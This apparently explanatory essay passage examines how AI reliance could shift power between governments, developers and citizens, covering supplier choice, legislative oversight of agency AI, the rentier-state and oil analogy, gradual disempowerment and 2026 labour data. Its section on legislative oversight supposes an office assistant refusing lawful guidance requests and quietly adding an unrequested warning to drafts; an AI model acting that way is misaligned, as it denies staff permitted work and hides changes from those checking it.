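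Having several suppliers also protects a government from a company that suddenly changes its rules. However, it weakens companies' rules as a check on the government, because the government can send each task to the model least likely to refuse it.

A country that wants more control can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. If it lacks the skills, another member of its regional or language group can adapt a model for the whole group. AI Singapore, a national programme, has done something similar with its SEA-LION models, which adapt open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages. These models mainly address gaps in language and local knowledge, but a group of governments could use the same method to change how a model handles public business.

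Running its own adapted model frees a country from a foreign company's usage policies and surprise updates, but the country still needs chips from a few suppliers. Agencies also tend to prefer the big developers' products, which come with technical support and contractual guarantees. Further training may not remove all the original developer's outlook, so the country would have to test the adapted model on its own political questions. Someone also has to decide whose values to put in, which could be harder for ten governments than for one.

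### What a legislature can usefully control

A legislature could itself write the specification for AI used in public offices, which would give the rules a democratic basis that no company can supply. But a specification has to cover thousands of situations and be revised often, and parliaments are slow. A governing majority could also order every ministry's assistant to present the majority's policies favourably.

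Legislators could do more good by controlling the procedure. They could require each agency to publish its system prompts and the purpose of any fine-tuning, and require suppliers to list the refusals that an agency cannot override. American agencies must already give staff a way to report biased answers, and a law could extend this to refusals of lawful requests. If the benefits office recorded hundreds of refusals to help with guidance on the new penalties, parliament could reconsider the law, tell the office to change supplier, or accept that staff will write the guidance themselves.

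The extra warning would not appear in such records, because nobody would have reported it. The office's lawyers would have to compare the assistant's drafts with the law line by line to find it, as they should with a new employee's work.

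## Who can act when AI weakens citizens' economic leverage?

Checks by parliaments and lawyers work only if a government has some reason to listen to them. Elections are one reason. Another is that governments need people to pay taxes, work and serve in the army, so people can demand something in return. In 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The war had made those people hard to ignore, though historians give other reasons for the reform too.

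AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Developers can do very little about this, because the harm comes from models doing useful work well. Governments have stronger tools, though some work only while people still have bargaining power.

### Why a government needs its people

In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, and taxes on company profits about 11%. If AI takes over much of the country's work, money that used to go to workers as wages will go as profit to the owners of AI systems and of the firms that use them. The government can tax those profits instead, and it can replace some of its own officials, police officers and soldiers with AI. A government that does both loses less when citizens refuse to cooperate.

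Suppose taxes on ordinary people's wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue, and a long general strike eliminates a fifth of that. The government loses 16% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and ordinary people's share falls to 30%, the same strike costs the government only 6%, so it has less reason to make concessions even though the strikers are just as numerous and angry.

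Citizens would still have their votes, which can strongly influence governments even when voters have little economic leverage. Most retired people don't work or serve in the army, yet few governments dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners also benefit from other people's leverage, because a government that wants to ignore an election result needs workers, officials and soldiers to cooperate.

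### What oil did to democracy

The closest historical comparison is the rentier state, which is funded largely by income such as oil sales instead of taxes on its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion, region and earlier type of government. For every percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports, a country scored 0.0346 points lower five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. At 45% of GDP, about Angola's level, the difference is roughly 1.5 points.

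Dependence on other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs more people and brings less money directly to the state, so this difference fits the leverage argument. But taxation seems to explain only a modest part of oil's effect. The estimated effect shrank by 17% when Ross accounted for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes. Oil money may also pay for patronage and security forces.

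Later researchers questioned whether oil was the cause. Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect lost statistical significance under a method that essentially compares each country with its own past. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that the pattern could be explained by lasting differences between countries that the earlier studies had not measured. They found no resource curse in data going back to 1800. In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that this might be true before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse had appeared since about 1980, after governments in developing countries gained control of the oil money.

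Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that the field is perhaps further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

The effect of resource money on democracy appears to depend heavily on the institutions a country had before the money arrived. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Masi et al. (2024) find that resource income weakens governments' ability to collect taxes, but not in countries whose institutions constrain the executive. If AI income affects governments the way oil income does, established democracies are better protected than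 the term "rentier state" suggests.

The comparison with oil is imperfect and could overstate or understate the threat to citizens' leverage. Oil income often goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, many of them foreign, so a government may come to depend on those companies instead of being free to do as it likes. But advanced AI might also do the jobs of clerks and soldiers, which oil cannot.

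### Losing several kinds of leverage together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The paper argues that the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

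In this scenario, competition erodes people's control even if nobody plans a takeover and no AI system seeks power. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to faster rivals, and states that do the same fall behind other states. Firms then use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that favor further automation. People might become richer while losing influence, because benefits or shares could replace their wages without giving them any say over what the economy produces.

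Suppose a government plans to abolish unemployment benefit. In the past, workers could strike, newspapers and churches could turn opinion against the plan, and police officers could refuse to break up the protests. If one of these failed, another might still succeed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI is unusual because it could weaken economic, ideological, political and military leverage at the same time. Machines could keep factories running during the strike, surveillance could identify its organisers, and autonomous weapons could replace officers who refuse orders.

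These losses are at very different stages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as still largely in development. AI persuasion reaches few voters, and its effects fade within months. The loss of economic leverage is the easiest of the four to quantify.

### Wages, jobs and concentration in 2026

American workers received 52.8% of the value of output in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). That is the lowest share since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929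 in which workers get less than half.

Much of the fall in labor's share of income since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have caused all of it. Labor's share can also fall without anyone losing a job, if profits grow faster than pay. Company profits rose by 9% in the second quarter.

Evidence that AI has eliminated jobs is weaker. American employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January to October 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site. They blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, and for only 1,265 in October 2026. These are employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to say that it is adopting AI than that its sales are poor. The total is also small compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers usually lay off each month.

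US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, as quoted in IANS's *US* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he also saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, and warned that workers would find it hard to adjust to a rapid change.

The supply of AI is highly concentrated at some levels. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build the strongest models. But they compete hard, and Barr credits this competition with keeping access to AI relatively broad.

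None of these figures shows that democracy has weakened. Nobody has demonstrated that the fall in labour's share of national income since 2000 made the American government less responsive, let alone that AI did. Labour's share is also a poor measure of workers' leverage. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income, but in January 2019 a few absences disrupted flights at New York's LaGuardia airport, and a 35-day government shutdown ended the same day. Researchers could measure leverage better by estimating how much of the economy and the state would stop if a group of workers stayed at home, and tracking how that changes as employers adopt AI.

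### When the model works as intended

Suppose a model lets each of an insurance company's 100 clerks process twice as many claims. The company could keep all 100 and settle claims faster, or keep only 50. The model receives the same lawful, harmless requests either way. Training it to refuse them would take away a useful tool, and making it more accurate would let the company manage with even fewer clerks. Any harm comes from thousands of employers' staffing decisions, which a developer's filters and written rules do not control.

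Developers can design products to assist workers instead of replacing them. For example, a claims tool can explain its reasoning to a clerk who makes the decision. But employers can still connect the same model to software that needs no clerk. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its API was automation, in which the customer hands over a task. A developer that blocked such uses would lose those customers to a rival.

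Low prices for AI and wide access to it would help small firms compete with large ones. Barr describes a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, like the internet, with widely shared gains. But lower prices make it cheaper to replace workers with AI, so this remedy spreads business ownership more than it protects wages. A company that sells below cost also needs investors willing to cover its losses, and the largest companies can sustain losses the longest.

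Developers can also promise to share their profits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, after arguing that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, which could do a lot of good. But donors choose where their gifts go, and the people who depend on those gifts have little leverage over them.

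A slower release would give workers and governments more time. But one company delaying alone would add little time, because its rivals can fill the gap. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, rivals moved to supply it instead. Competitors could agree on a common delay, but without a government's approval the agreement might break competition law.

Publishing detailed data on which tasks customers automate may be the most useful thing a developer can do alone, because it lets unions and governments see changes coming. The developer loses few sales by doing this, and outsiders cannot collect the data.

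### Taxing AI without becoming a rentier state

Governments can move taxes from wages to profits if profits take a growing share of income. Large companies can shift profits between countries, so this works better when governments cooperate. More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules. Those groups include most of the biggest AI firms.

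If a tax on AI profits succeeded in paying for generous benefits, it could also create the dependence described in the leverage argument. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states funded mainly by AI profits will have little incentive to represent their citizens. Norway offers a partial answer. It taxes oil profits at 78%, puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, so the government still needs its citizens' taxes for most of its spending.

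Alaska gives residents a more direct share of its oil income. It has invested part of it since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. A similar dividend from AI would be more secure if the constitution protected it or if people owned the shares themselves. Ownership is now very unequal. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half about 2%, according to figures Yam News attributes to Barr's speech.

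Government ownership of a company does not necessarily give the public control over it. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A larger stake with full voting rights would give more power to the president who controlled it, but not necessarily to voters.

### Competition, public computers and unions

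Competition law can limit the power of dominant AI companies, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020. In September 2025 a judge declined to break up the company but barred exclusive contracts for several products, including its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Such rulings affect which companies profit from AI but do not make workers harder to replace. Stronger competition may even speed up automation by lowering prices.

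Public supercomputers give universities and small firms an alternative to renting computing power from the largest companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips that summer. Isambard-AI is valuable for research, including independent tests of companies' models, but a government would have to spend far more to train rival models.

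Labour law protects workers' leverage more directly. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They won because the studios still needed them. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, and works councils can call in an expert when an employer introduces AI. These rights would remain in law even if workers lost bargaining power, though a later government could repeal them. Unions and legislators therefore have good reason to seek such rights before employers can do without workers.

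### How much time do institutions have?

Many sceptics accept that AI is powerful but expect it to change society slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. For instance, a model might design a drug quickly, but testing it on patients still takes years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

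The adoption figures partly support them. Yam News reports that only about 17 to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, although large firms used it more. Voters can also slow AI's progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI buildout helped decide the American midterms of November 2026, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

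Waiting is risky if institutions lose the ability to adapt in the meantime, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear. Competition could also weaken the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, as firms press regulators to approve what their rivals already use abroad. Both sides still want governments to act. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reforms to institutions and plan to study how AI disrupts the labour market. Legislators may have decades to change taxes and labour law if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, but otherwise workers could lose much of their bargaining power in less time than a competition case takes.
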